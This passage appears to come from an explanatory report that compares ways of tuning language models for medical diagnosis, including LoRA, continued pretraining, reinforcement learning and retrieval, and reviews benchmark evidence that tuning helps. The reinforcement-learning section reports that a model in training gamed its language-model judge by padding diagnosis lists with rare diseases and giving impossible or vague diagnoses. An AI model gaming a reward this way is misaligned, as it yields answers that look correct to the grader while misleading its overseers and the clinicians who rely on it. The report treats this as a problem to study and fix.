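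Thinking Machines treats a token of training text as carrying on the order of one bit of information, and counts 3 million added weights for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 1, or about 48 million at rank 16. Chen and colleagues' 20,000 reasoning examples, at 712 tokens each, total about 14 million tokens. By this rough estimate, they should fit in the weights added at rank 16, but a billion tokens of medical text would not.

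Developers usually train all the weights in continued pretraining, which applies the same loss to every token of plain text. Continued pretraining makes sense when they have a lot of text and few questions, or want to teach a model medical vocabulary in another language. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), researchers trained models with 7 and 24 billion weights for two epochs on German medical text, splitting the work across several GPUs. Ren and colleagues describe other designs. MedFound's developers mixed biomedical literature with clinical data, Baichuan-M1's gradually introduced harder material, and EHR-R1's used records of 3.5 million patients over time.

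Training on more text does not guarantee that a model gains knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026), a model with fewer than a billion weights, continued pretraining on 1.26 billion tokens. Its perplexity on medical text, a rescaled measure of the loss per token, fell by about half. Its accuracy on MedMCQA rose only from 26.5% to 26.7%, when guessing gives 25%. The model had learned the style of medical text but not facts it could use in an exam. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra pretraining raised perplexity in the target field.

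### Correcting the small model's own mistakes

All of the training described so far uses the same examples whatever the model already knows. Su, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MedThink*, added a round of tuning on the questions that the model gets wrong. They tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen-7B, with the much larger Qwen-72B as the teacher:

1. A filter removed about 80% of 68,000 Chinese exam questions, leaving 13,887.
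2. The teacher wrote an explanation of the relevant medical knowledge for each question, such as the mechanism of a disease.
3. The small model trained on the questions, answers and explanations.
4. It then answered the training questions, and the teacher marked its answers.
5. For each wrong answer, the teacher wrote corrective reasoning that explained the mistake and led to the right answer.
6. The small model trained again, only on these questions, with the explanations and the corrective reasoning.

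The paper's formulas treat the teacher model's answer as correct. The large teacher model scored 67 out of 100 on these exam questions, so a model trained this way would learn some errors.

For gastroenterology, Su and colleagues used 955 questions from MedQA, 755 for training and 200 for testing. They report 56.4% for MedThink and 53.8% for the best alternative. Their detailed results show that 53.8% is the score of the untuned model, and that both figures include the training questions:

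| Training | Right out of 755 training questions | Right out of 200 new questions | Right out of all 955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 402 | 112 | 514 (53.8%) |
| One round | 403 | 118 | 521 (54.6%) |
| Answers only | 408 | 107 | 515 (53.9%) |
| Two rounds, with right and wrong patterns | 408 | 122 | 530 (55.5%) |
| MedThink | 423 | 116 | 539 (56.4%) |

On the 200 new questions, MedThink got four more right than the untuned model but scored lower than two of its rivals. A score of 58% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Because the models answered the same questions, a fairer test counts only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 40 of these, MedThink would have been right on 22 and the untuned model on 18, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. If the models also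 differed on a fifth of the questions in a larger test, a gap of 2.6 points would need about 1,100 new questions to be statistically significant by the usual test. These results do not show that MedThink works better in gastroenterology than simpler tuning.

The tuned model still missed 44% of the questions it had trained on. The teacher in this experiment was Qwen2-7.5B-Instruct, the same model as the student, so its explanations and corrections probably contained many of the student's own mistakes.

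MedThink did better on conversations between doctors and patients, rising from 79 to 89 out of 100. On the Chinese exam questions, it rose from 22.4 to 27.3, but a rival that mixed in general data reached 49. Training on corrected answers without reasons can do more damage than leaving the errors alone. When Su and colleagues retrained the model this way, its score fell from 68 to 44 on the conversations and from 22 to 3 on another set of medical questions.

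### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce text that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning scores text that the model writes itself. Reinforcement learning suits questions with a definite answer, because a checker can compare the model's answer with the reference answer.

Chen and colleagues used the other half of their 40,000 problems for this in 2024. The supervised model answered each problem, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched the reference. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one 0.1. An answer without reasoning first earned 0, so the model had a reason to keep the format even when it did not know the diagnosis. The reward also included a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

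reward = points − 0.03 × drift

The drift measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved. The penalty keeps training stable when the only other signal is a single number for a whole page of text. The training algorithm, PPO, also estimates the expected reward for each problem. It raises the probability of tokens in texts whose reward is above the estimate, lowers it for texts whose reward is below, and limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

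The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4 across seven medical and biological tests before tuning, 59.8 after the supervised stage and 63.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped more when models wrote longer reasoning. It added 1.1 points for a model that answered directly, 2.6 for one that wrote a linear chain of reasoning and 3.6 for one trained on the full search. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer texts give the model more ways to find a rewarded path.

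The reward was sometimes wrong because it relied on GPT-4o's verdicts. When the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts, 94.5% were correct. Simple text matching was correct only 74.5% of the time because diseases have many names. GPT-4o also judged only the final answer, so the model earned the full point for naming the right disease even if its reasoning was faulty.

LoRA seems well suited to training in which each attempt is marked right or wrong. In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics, it matched full tuning even at rank 1. Each verdict carries about one bit, so 320,000 attempts supply only about 320,000 bits, far less than the 3 million added weights can hold. None of these medical studies reports testing whether LoRA matches full tuning.

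### Training a model to ask for tests

Exam questions give the model all the findings at once, but a doctor has to decide which tests to order. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. In the first of two turns, the model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, lists up to ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, and names further tests, such as stains for particular proteins. In the second, it receives the results and gives one final diagnosis.

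The reward for the list depends on its length n and on the position i of the right diagnosis:

reward = e^(−i/τ) ÷ [e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)]

If the right diagnosis is missing, the reward is 0. Hua and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for the first turn, so a list of five with the right diagnosis second would earn 0.20, and moving it to the top would earn 0.71. For the final turn they raised τ to 1.5. At that setting, a list of five with the right diagnosis first earns only 0.50, while a correct diagnosis given alone earns 1, which pushes the model to settle on one answer. The model also earns a bonus of 0.1 for tests that would distinguish between the listed diseases, and loses 0.5 for each breach of the required format.

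A second language model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as the judge and awarded these points. The model in training learned to exploit the judge by adding rare diseases to every list, proposing diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex, and offering diagnoses so vague that the judge matched them to many diseases. Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for impossible and overly vague diagnoses. The judge treated a diagnosis as too vague if it fitted most of the similar but wrong diseases that the original case report had considered.

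The training set had 959 Chinese cases, of which only 287 came with real test results. A simulator supplied the missing results. It first reused any results in the case report, then consulted a knowledge base of more than 24,000 links between diseases and stains, and finally relied on the language model DeepSeek-R1's own knowledge. The simulator also received the true diagnosis. It ran separately from the reinforcement learning, so the model did not practise requesting a test and then using the result.

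Training Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, took about 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 320 GPU-hours. The judge occupied four of the GPUs. In a trial that didn't judge tests, training took about 28 hours. A smaller judge nearly halved the compute used for judging but made serious errors. By comparison, Hua and colleagues used LoRA to tune a model with 32 billion weights on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 in about 12 hours on eight older A100 GPUs.

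They tested the models on 386 new cases, 276 from a hospital's teaching material and 110 from English-language pathology websites. Three language models judged the answers, and the table gives the average percentages:

| Model | Right diagnosis in the first list | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untuned | 62.4 | 45.0 |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 63.6 | 48.2 |
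| Supervised fine-tuning, 7 billion weights | 49.6 | 30.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 32 billion weights | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion weights | 64.8 | 38.2 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning at the same model size, by 15 points on the first list of possible diagnoses and 8 points on the final diagnosis. The small model also matched much larger ones on the first list, but its lists averaged more than seven diagnoses, and its final diagnosis was about ten points less accurate than that of the best 32-billion-parameter models. It was good at naming candidates but much worse at using the results to rule them out. Hua and colleagues measure its gains against the untuned 32-billion-parameter model and report no diagnostic scores for its own base model, so how much the training added is unknown.

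These scores probably overstate how well the model would do with a real laboratory. The simulator is given the true diagnosis, so it can return textbook results, while real stains can be faint or contradictory. GPT-5 judged 84.8% of the simulator's results to be correct.

In one published case, the model's answer would earn the full reward despite flaws in its reasoning. A 65-year-old man with a history of liver cancer has a large mass in the floor of his mouth. The model lists liver cancer first, followed by eight other diagnoses, several of which are the same cancers with "metastatic" added, and requests a long series of stains. One of these, CD34, comes back positive. The model takes this as a sign that the tumour arose from epithelial tissue, although CD34 mainly marks blood vessels. Its final diagnosis, liver cancer, is correct.

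### Choosing the settings, and spotting mistakes

The size of the base model probably matters most. Tuning raised the score of Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model by 8.5 points and that of their 70-billion-weight model by only 3.1, but the small model still finished at 63.9, below the large one's untuned score of 70.3. The larger model is usually the better starting point for developers whose hardware can run it. If the base is too small, perplexity falls while exam scores stay close to guessing, as happened with MedLLM. In a diagnostic model, a warning sign is that it often lists the right disease but doesn't choose it as the final answer.

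The number of epochs depends on the amount and variety of the data. Kang and colleagues used one or two epochs on more than a million patients, whereas Hua and colleagues used 15 on about 1,500 supervised examples. With too few epochs, the loss is still falling when training stops, and the model gets many of its training questions wrong. With too many, the loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on held-out questions starts to rise. This also happens when the learning rate is too high. If the loss hardly moves under LoRA, the learning rate may be too low, and a developer can try raising it before giving up on the method. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full tuning is.

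Mixing general data into the training set helps a model keep skills that medical examples do not exercise. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of the medical model Me-LLaMA used four parts medical data to one part general. Chen and colleagues added 5,000 general questions to their 40,000 medical ones. In Su and colleagues' experiments, adding general data to the corrected examples raised the score on Chinese exam questions from 22 to 35 but barely changed the score on conversations. With too little general data, scores outside the trained task fall, which a developer will notice only by testing for it. Hua and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model, tuned on Chinese pathology cases, gained 5.5 points on the English MedQA questions but lost 2.6 on the Chinese ones. With too much general data, medical scores hardly rise above the base model's. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024)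 found that forgetting tends to grow with longer training, so a developer who adds epochs should repeat the general tests as well as the medical ones.

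## How much more accurate does tuning make a model?

A fair test of what tuning adds gives the tuned model and its base model the same questions. Models from different developers differ in size, age and general skill, and any of these can change a score by more than medical training does. When nobody has tested the base model, the next best comparison is with a general model of about the same size and age.

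Even comparing a tuned model with its base model can overstate the value of the medical data. Many base models answer immediately, while their tuned versions write out reasoning steps first. The measured improvement then includes any gain from the longer reasoning, which a developer could have achieved without medical data.

### Small gains across many tests

Warner and colleagues published the widest set of comparisons, Medmarks, in May 2026. It has 30 benchmarks, of which 19 have checkable answers and 11 are open-ended and marked by other language models. It compares 61 models but has 71 entries, because some models appear at several reasoning settings or levels of compression.

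Medmarks ranks models by mean win rate. On each benchmark, every model meets every other model, and the higher score wins:

win rate = (rivals beaten + half of rivals tied) ÷ all rivals

A model that beats 34 of 70 other models and ties with two has a win rate of 0.50. The overall win rate is an average across benchmarks, weighted by the logarithm of the number of questions, so MedQA, with 1,270 questions, counts only about one and a half times as much as a benchmark with 100.

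A model's win rate measures how often it beats the other models in the table, so a win rate of 0.50 doesn't mean that half its answers were right. Beating another model by one question counts the same as beating it by five hundred. The win rate also depends on which models are in the table. Eight of the 71 entries are versions of Qwen3 30B, a general model from Alibaba, so a model that overtakes it can gain eight wins at once.

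With 70 rivals, a rise of 0.014 means beating one more of them on an average benchmark. The table gives the results on checkable tasks, along with the computing time that each model needed to complete them on Nvidia's H100 GPUs:

| Base model | Tuned model | Win rate, base | Win rate, tuned | Extra rivals beaten | GPU hours, base | GPU hours, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | 4.0 | 3 | 25 |
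| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | 2.9 | 6 | 40 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 | 2.5 | 17 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 3.6 | 6 | 47 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.3 | 403 | 241 |

Four of the five tuned models beat their bases, though the gains were modest. Warner and colleagues found that the gains of MedGemma and AntAngelMed held on most of the benchmarks. These four models also needed four to nine times as much GPU time as their bases, probably because they write much longer answers. Warner and colleagues did not have time to optimise the settings for every model, so the GPU times are rough estimates.

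Baichuan-M2's gain of 0.052 is hard to attribute to medical training alone, because Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base model is not. Qwen3 30B, a newer general reasoning model of similar size, scored 0.559, slightly above Baichuan-M2. Baichuan-M3 is the only one of the five whose base was already a strong reasoning model, and it did not improve on checkable tasks.

Both Baichuan models did better on open-ended tasks, where Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.568, against 0.516 for its base, and Baichuan-M2 had 0.476, against 0.413 for Qwen3 30B. But Warner and colleagues tested only 12 models on these tasks, so Baichuan-M3's lead of 0.052 means it beat about one more rival than its base did for every two benchmarks, on average. The Baichuan team also trained with checklists similar to those in HealthBench, one of the 11 open-ended benchmarks, which probably helped. However, Warner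 and colleagues suspect that Baichuan-M3 lost its base's ability to call tools such as a calculator.

Across all the checkable tasks, the top five places went to general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a win rate of 0.663. Baichuan-M3, the best of the six medical models, came eighth. Tuning looks less effective when medical models are compared with general models of similar size than when they are compared with their own base models. Qwen3 4B, a general reasoning model, had a win rate of 0.489 against MedGemma 4B's 0.378, a gap twice as large as MedGemma 4B's gain over its base. MedGemma 27B only matched Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of its size.

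### Exam questions and hospital records

Ren and colleagues report accuracy instead of win rates for 13 tuned models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They first tested the models on eight existing benchmarks, mostly exam questions, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Twelve of the 13 beat their base models, by 2 to 10 percentage points on average.

MedGemma 4B and BioMed-R1 gained the most. MedGemma 4B rose from 44.0% to 51.6%, and BioMed-R1 scored 61.3%, up from 51.5% for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ren and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of about 17% and 19%. A relative improvement is the gain divided by the starting score, so the same gain looks larger when the base model is weaker. MedGemma's gain of 7.6 percentage points would be a relative improvement of under 12% for a model that started at 66%.

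The published weights of ClinicalGPT-R1, the model whose accuracy fell, are probably faulty. When asked how to stop a cough, it repeated its answer several times, then produced an unrelated question about the sodium–potassium pump in cells and a problem in set theory.

Untuned Qwen3-8B had the highest average, at 66.0%. Qwen3-4B, with half as many weights, scored 62.5% and also beat every tuned model. Most of the tuned models were built on base models released in 2024, and a year of progress in general models raised scores more than the medical tuning did.

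Tuning raised accuracy by more than the average on two benchmarks. On ReDis-QA, a set of questions about rare diseases, two tuned models reached 83.9%, against about 73% for their bases and 77.8% for Qwen3-8B. On MedXpertQA, which has specialist-level questions with about ten options each, AlphaMed scored 23.0%, against 12.9% for its base and 18.2% for Qwen3-8B. Its developers used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, with no reasoning written by a teacher model. But tuning lowered AlphaMed's score on JMED, a Chinese benchmark of clinical cases, from 42.5% to 29.4%. Six of the seven models tuned from Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than their base on JMED, probably because most of their training material was in English.

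Ren and colleagues then built MR-Bench to see whether the gains carry over to real records. They took 1,000 hospital admissions from the anonymised database MIMIC-IV, 250 from each of four periods. The model receives the patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and medicines on admission, and has to pick the missing drugs or the right procedures from eight options. More than one option can be correct, and some of the wrong drugs were included because they interact dangerously with the right ones. Because the model is given the diagnoses, MR-Bench measures treatment decisions.

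The table gives average accuracy on both sets of tests, in percent:

| Base model | Tuned model | Eight benchmarks, base | Eight benchmarks, tuned | MR-Bench, base | MR-Bench, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 44.0 | 51.6 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | m1 | 54.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HuatuoGPT-o1 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HuatuoGPT-o1 | 51.5 | 57.8 | 28.5 | 37.3 |
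| Llama 3.1 8B | MedReason | 51.5 | 55.3 | 28.5 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioMed-R1 | 51.5 | 61.3 | 28.5 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedS³ | 51.5 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 66.0 | – | 43.6 | – |

MedGemma 4B, one of the two models that gained most on the existing benchmarks, lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on hospital records. The models built on Llama improved by 23% to 52% in relative terms, but they started from very low accuracy. For example, the developers of HuatuoGPT-o1 used the same method on Llama and Qwen2.5. It added 8.8 points to Llama and 0.6 to Qwen2.5, but the Qwen version still scored higher.

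Ren and colleagues suggest that most medical tuning data, which come from exams or from other models, do not reflect the complexity of real records. That would explain the results for MedGemma 4B and m1 but not for the Llama models, which improved after tuning on the same kinds of data. A strong base model seems to matter at least as much. No small model scored higher than Qwen3-8B (43.6%), and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 had the highest score in the table (64.1%).

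The method may also have slightly favoured the tuned models. Ren and colleagues tested them with their developers' own prompts where the developers had published test code, but gave all the general models the same prompt.

### Tuned models that did worse

The most striking failure is Meditron-70B, which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, made from Meta's Llama 2 by continued pretraining on research papers, guidelines and textbooks. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three general models on patient records from a Brazilian teaching hospital. Twelve of the patients had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart and gut, and twelve had visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic infection, which causes long fevers and an enlarged liver and spleen. Each model read each case in Portuguese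 and listed the five most likely diagnoses. It did this twice, once prompted to act as a male doctor and once as a female doctor, and the doctor's gender made no significant difference.

These are the numbers of patients, out of 12, for whom the list included the right disease:

| Model | Chagas disease, male / female prompt | Visceral leishmaniasis, male / female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12 / 12 | 10 / 11 |
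| Llama 3 70B | 5 / 7 | 9 / 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Meditron-70B | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |

Five infectious-disease specialists also judged every suggestion, without knowing which model had written it. On average, they found 1.0 to 1.7 of Meditron's five suggestions plausible, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 for Llama 3 70B.

The test had only 12 patients per disease, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 2 out of 12 is wide, from 5% to 45%. It overlaps with the interval for Llama 3 70B for Chagas disease but not for leishmaniasis. The test also included no patients with other illnesses, so a model that always listed both diseases would have scored 100%. Finally, Meditron is built on Llama 2, and the study compares it with the newer Llama 3 rather than with its own base model.

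*Beyond generalist LLMs* (2026), a study of a group of rheumatic diseases, offers a closer comparison. On its 222 questions, Meditron-70B scored 40.8% and the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 63.6%. Meditron did much worse on questions with one right answer (38.7% against 69.1%) but better on the 28 questions with several (55.3% against 25.5%). Continued pretraining on medical text seems to have left Meditron worse at single-answer questions than a model of the same size and family that Meta had trained for conversation.

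Similar results had already appeared in 2024. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, looked for tests that the tuned models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used 347 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), all multiple-choice. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

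| Base model | Tuned model | NEJM, base | NEJM, tuned | JAMA, base | JAMA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meditron-7B | 26.8 | 4.9 | 44.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Med42-70B | 43.5 | 56.5 | 45.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral-7B | 46.4 | 37.2 | 52.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM-8B | 64.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.6 | 74.1 | 65.0 | 66.4 |

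Med42-70B scored clearly higher than its base model, OpenBioLLM-70B matched its base, and the small models in the table scored far lower than theirs. Some of these drops probably have little to do with medical knowledge. Meditron-7B's score of 4.9% is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange the prompt before the model produced comprehensible text.

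Larger tuned models also did worse than untuned ones on other tasks. In assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 7.4 out of 100 for exact codes, while untuned Llama 3 70B scored 19.7.

Dorfner and colleagues propose that the models lost general skills during tuning, or that their developers tested repeatedly on the same exam questions and kept the versions that happened to do well on them. They also suggest that continued pretraining did more damage than supervised fine-tuning alone, but say their data are too limited to confirm this. OpenBioLLM-8B does not fit this idea well, since it had only supervised fine-tuning and still lost more than 30 points. All of these models are now old, and the study is better evidence that tuning can do harm than of how often it does so today.

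### Tuning for one group of diseases

Specialist models should have the best chance of beating general ones, because developers can focus training on a narrow subject. *Beyond generalist LLMs* describes SpAD-LLM, a model that diagnoses spondyloarthritis, a group of inflammatory diseases that mainly affect the spine and the joints at its base. Patients with the form that affects the spine wait an average of 6.8 years for a diagnosis.

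The developers used LoRA to tune the model on two sets of question-answer pairs. For general knowledge, they took 150,000 pairs from public collections. For the specialty, they drew 40,000 pairs from 80,000 patient records at one Chinese hospital, and two senior rheumatologists reviewed and corrected these pairs. The developers deliberately included records of conditions that doctors mistake for spondyloarthritis, such as rheumatoid arthritis and infections of the same joints.

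All six models that the developers tuned on this material improved:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 62.4 | 28.4 |
| SpAD-LLM, 34 billion weights | 51.2 | 92.4 | 41.2 |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 62.1 | 78.5 | 16.4 |
| Baichuan 13B | 62.5 | 79.8 | 17.3 |
| SpAD-LLM, 10 billion weights | 63.6 | 86.1 | 22.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.2 | 83.7 | 11.5 |

These gains are much larger than those on general exams. However, the larger SpAD-LLM gained 41 points partly because its base model scored only 51.2%. Yi-34B, a public general model with the same architecture and number of weights, scored 75.6% without tuning.

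In the main result, SpAD-LLM scored 92.36% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.05%. SpAD-LLM's developers conclude from this that specialisation is "a categorical necessity" in high-stakes fields. The gap between the two scores is about 14 questions out of 222, a little more than chance would usually produce. On the 28 questions with several right answers, GPT-4 scored higher, at 78.7% against 75.2%.

In one published example, the models had to identify which of five conditions is not a common complication of ankylosing spondylitis, the best-known disease in the group. SpAD-LLM correctly chose renal tubular acidosis, a kidney disorder. GPT-4 chose cauda equina syndrome, a compression or inflammation of nerve roots at the base of the spine, which is a rare but recognised late complication.

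The conclusion goes too far. GPT-4 was almost three years old when the study appeared in February 2026, and the developers tested no newer frontier model. They also wrote the benchmark, which includes 100 patient cases from the rheumatology department of a major hospital. That hospital may also have supplied the training records, so SpAD-LLM may have gained from knowing the style of the notes as well as the medicine. The developers warn that their hospital sees unusually severe and complex cases and that the model could miss milder disease elsewhere. They plan to test it at several hospitals.

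Two rheumatologists also rated the reasoning from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. SpAD-LLM scored 4.95 for relevance and 4.85 for medical professionalism, against 4.90 and 4.80 for GPT-4, but scored slightly lower for fluency and completeness. The two raters often disagreed before they settled on joint scores, so these differences are too small to mean much.

### A large model trained on patient records

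*A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) presents MedFound, which has 176 billion weights, many more than most of the other tuned models here. Its developers continued pretraining on medical text and real clinical records, then tuned the model to reason as doctors do when making a diagnosis. Experts supplied a small set of examples, the model generated further reasoning from them, and the developers trained it on the result. Ren and colleagues describe a last stage in which the developers taught the model to favour the answers that experts preferred.

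MedFound was more accurate than commercial models across several specialties, in tests that emphasized rare diseases. The tests don't show how much of this advantage came from tuning, because the commercial models also differ from MedFound in size and use of clinical records. The commercial models date from 2024 or earlier.

*A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* includes a reader study, a less common kind of test in which clinicians diagnose the same kind of cases with and without a model's help. Clinicians were more accurate with help from the paper's model, MedFound. This is closer to how a hospital would use such a model than any exam, although the clinicians worked from written cases. MedFound's developers restrict it to research and bar its clinical use.

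### What makes the gain large or small

The strength of the base model accounts for much of the variation in how much tuning helps. In the Medmarks pairs, excluding Baichuan-M2, the gain shrinks steadily as the base improves, from 0.057 for the weakest base to zero for the strongest. Chen and colleagues also found a smaller gain from tuning a large Llama than a small one, and among the spondyloarthritis models, Qwen 7B started highest and gained least. A strong general model has already been trained on a great deal of medical text, so tuning has less to add. Because base models have improved, results from 2023 or 2024 tend to exaggerate what a developer would gain by tuning a current model.

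Part of what a weak base gains is the ability to answer questions at all. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, examined three medical models and found that tuning had changed only a small part of each one's internal workings. They then isolated the shift that tuning had made in the weights, removed it, and repeated the medical tests:

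| Medical model | Starting model | Average with the shift | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloe-Alpha | Llama 3 8B, text prediction only | 72.4 | 25.3 |
| Aloe-Beta | Qwen2.5 7B, text prediction only | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5, already trained to follow instructions | 79.3 | 78.9 |

MediPhi lost only half a point, because its starting model could already follow instructions. Aloe-Alpha lost 47 points and fell to about the level of guessing on several multiple-choice tests. Llama 3 certainly had more medical knowledge before tuning than those scores suggest, so most of the loss must come from failing to follow instructions. A paper that compares a tuned model with a base model trained only to predict text will therefore report a large "medical" gain, most of which ordinary instruction training would have produced.

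The effect of tuning also depends on how closely the test resembles the training material. Tuning raised scores by 11 to 41 points when the same team prepared both the training data and the test for spondyloarthritis, and by 2 to 10 points on exam benchmarks, which resemble much of the data that developers tune on. On hospital records, the effect ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may see a larger gain than any published average, but it can confirm that gain only by testing the model on later patients whose records were not used in training.

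Developers often train a model to reason while also training it on medicine, and reasoning training alone can raise medical scores. Warner and colleagues compared general models with their reasoning versions, which had no special medical training. The win rate rose from 0.456 to 0.507 for Olmo 3.1 32B and from 0.532 to 0.559 for Qwen3 30B. These gains were about as large as those the MedGemma models got from medical tuning. In the Ministral family, however, reasoning training lowered scores on almost all the benchmarks.

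Some general models let the user choose how much reasoning the model writes, and increasing it can improve results without any training. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B had a win rate of 0.482 at its low setting and 0.536 at its high setting. This gain of 0.054 is close to the 0.057 that medical tuning added to Gemma 3 4B, but the high setting used about 21 times as much GPU time.

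## Would looking facts up, or using a general-purpose model, work better?

A hospital can get better answers without tuning a model, either by using retrieval to look facts up or by paying for a frontier model not tuned specifically for medicine. Researchers have recently compared both options with tuned models and medical products. Which works best depends on the kind of question and, in the studies of commercial products, on which product's users asked it.

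### How retrieval works

Part of the work in retrieval happens in advance and the rest when a question arrives. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, built a typical small system:

1. A program cuts the reference texts into chunks of 512 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Neighbouring chunks share 50 tokens, so that a sentence on the border usually appears whole in one of them.
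2. A small separate model turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores them.
3. When a question comes in, the same small model turns the question and its answer options into an embedding, and the program looks for the nearest chunks. It discards any with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
4. The program ranks the remaining chunks by a score that combines similarity of meaning with shared words.
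5. The three best chunks go into the prompt, with a note that they may not be relevant, and the model answers.

The score in step 4 is:

score = 0.6 × similarity of meaning + 0.4 × overlap in words

For the man with painful urination whose urine culture grows nothing, a chunk on urinary infections in general might have a similarity of 0.80 and a word overlap of 0.30, giving a combined score of 0.60. A chunk on urethral infections that ordinary cultures miss, with a similarity of 0.75 and an overlap of 0.50, would score 0.65 and rank above it. Word overlap helps most with drug names and other rare terms, which embeddings may not distinguish well.

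The model still has to read the chunks, determine whether they apply to this patient and reason to a diagnosis. If the search misses the right passage, the model can rely only on what it learned in training, and the chunks it does receive (up to three) may distract it.

### Tuning and retrieval on the same exam

Buskila tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, each with and without retrieval, on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. The reference texts were the explanations that accompany MedMCQA's training questions. Buskila left out the questions and answer options so that the search could not return an answer directly. Each model answered every question three times, and Buskila scored the majority answer.

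| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% (591 right) | 47.3% (602 right) |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% (678 right) | 51.4% (654 right) |

Without retrieval, MedGemma and Gemma were both right or both wrong on 898 of the 1,273 questions. Of the other 375, MedGemma got 231 right and Gemma got 144. The difference of 87 questions accounts for the whole 6.8-point gap between them.

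If the models were equally good, the 375 questions would split like coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √375 ÷ 2, or 9.7. MedGemma's 231 is about 43 more than the 188 expected, or 4.5 standard deviations. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

Retrieval changed whether Gemma was right on almost a quarter of the exam's questions. It corrected 156 answers and made 145 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 11. For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong, for a net loss of 24. If retrieval had no effect on overall accuracy, differences at least this large would occur by chance 56% of the time for Gemma and 16% for MedGemma, so neither is good evidence that retrieval changes overall accuracy.

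Buskila suggests several reasons why retrieval did not help. Licensing-exam questions mostly require the model to combine findings, which a retrieved passage cannot do for it. The MedMCQA explanations are broad but not authoritative. A model with 4 billion weights may have difficulty using three extra chunks while solving a case, and MedGemma had probably already learned much of their content. Buskila acknowledges that guidelines, textbooks matched to the exam or a better embedding model could change the result. Buskila also notes that the result does not extend to models with 70 billion weights or more, for which earlier work suggests larger gains from retrieval.

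The test conditions also put both models at a disadvantage. Buskila compressed the models to 4 bits per weight and required single-letter answers in a fixed format, which probably left little room for reasoning steps. MedGemma's score of 53.3 is about 11 points below the one Google reports for the same model.

Buskila concludes that a small clinic gains more reliably from switching to a tuned model than from building a retrieval system. That is reasonable for exam questions and models of this size, but the tuned model, MedGemma, is free to download. The comparison therefore leaves out what a developer would pay for data and computing to tune a model.

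### When the sources contain the answer

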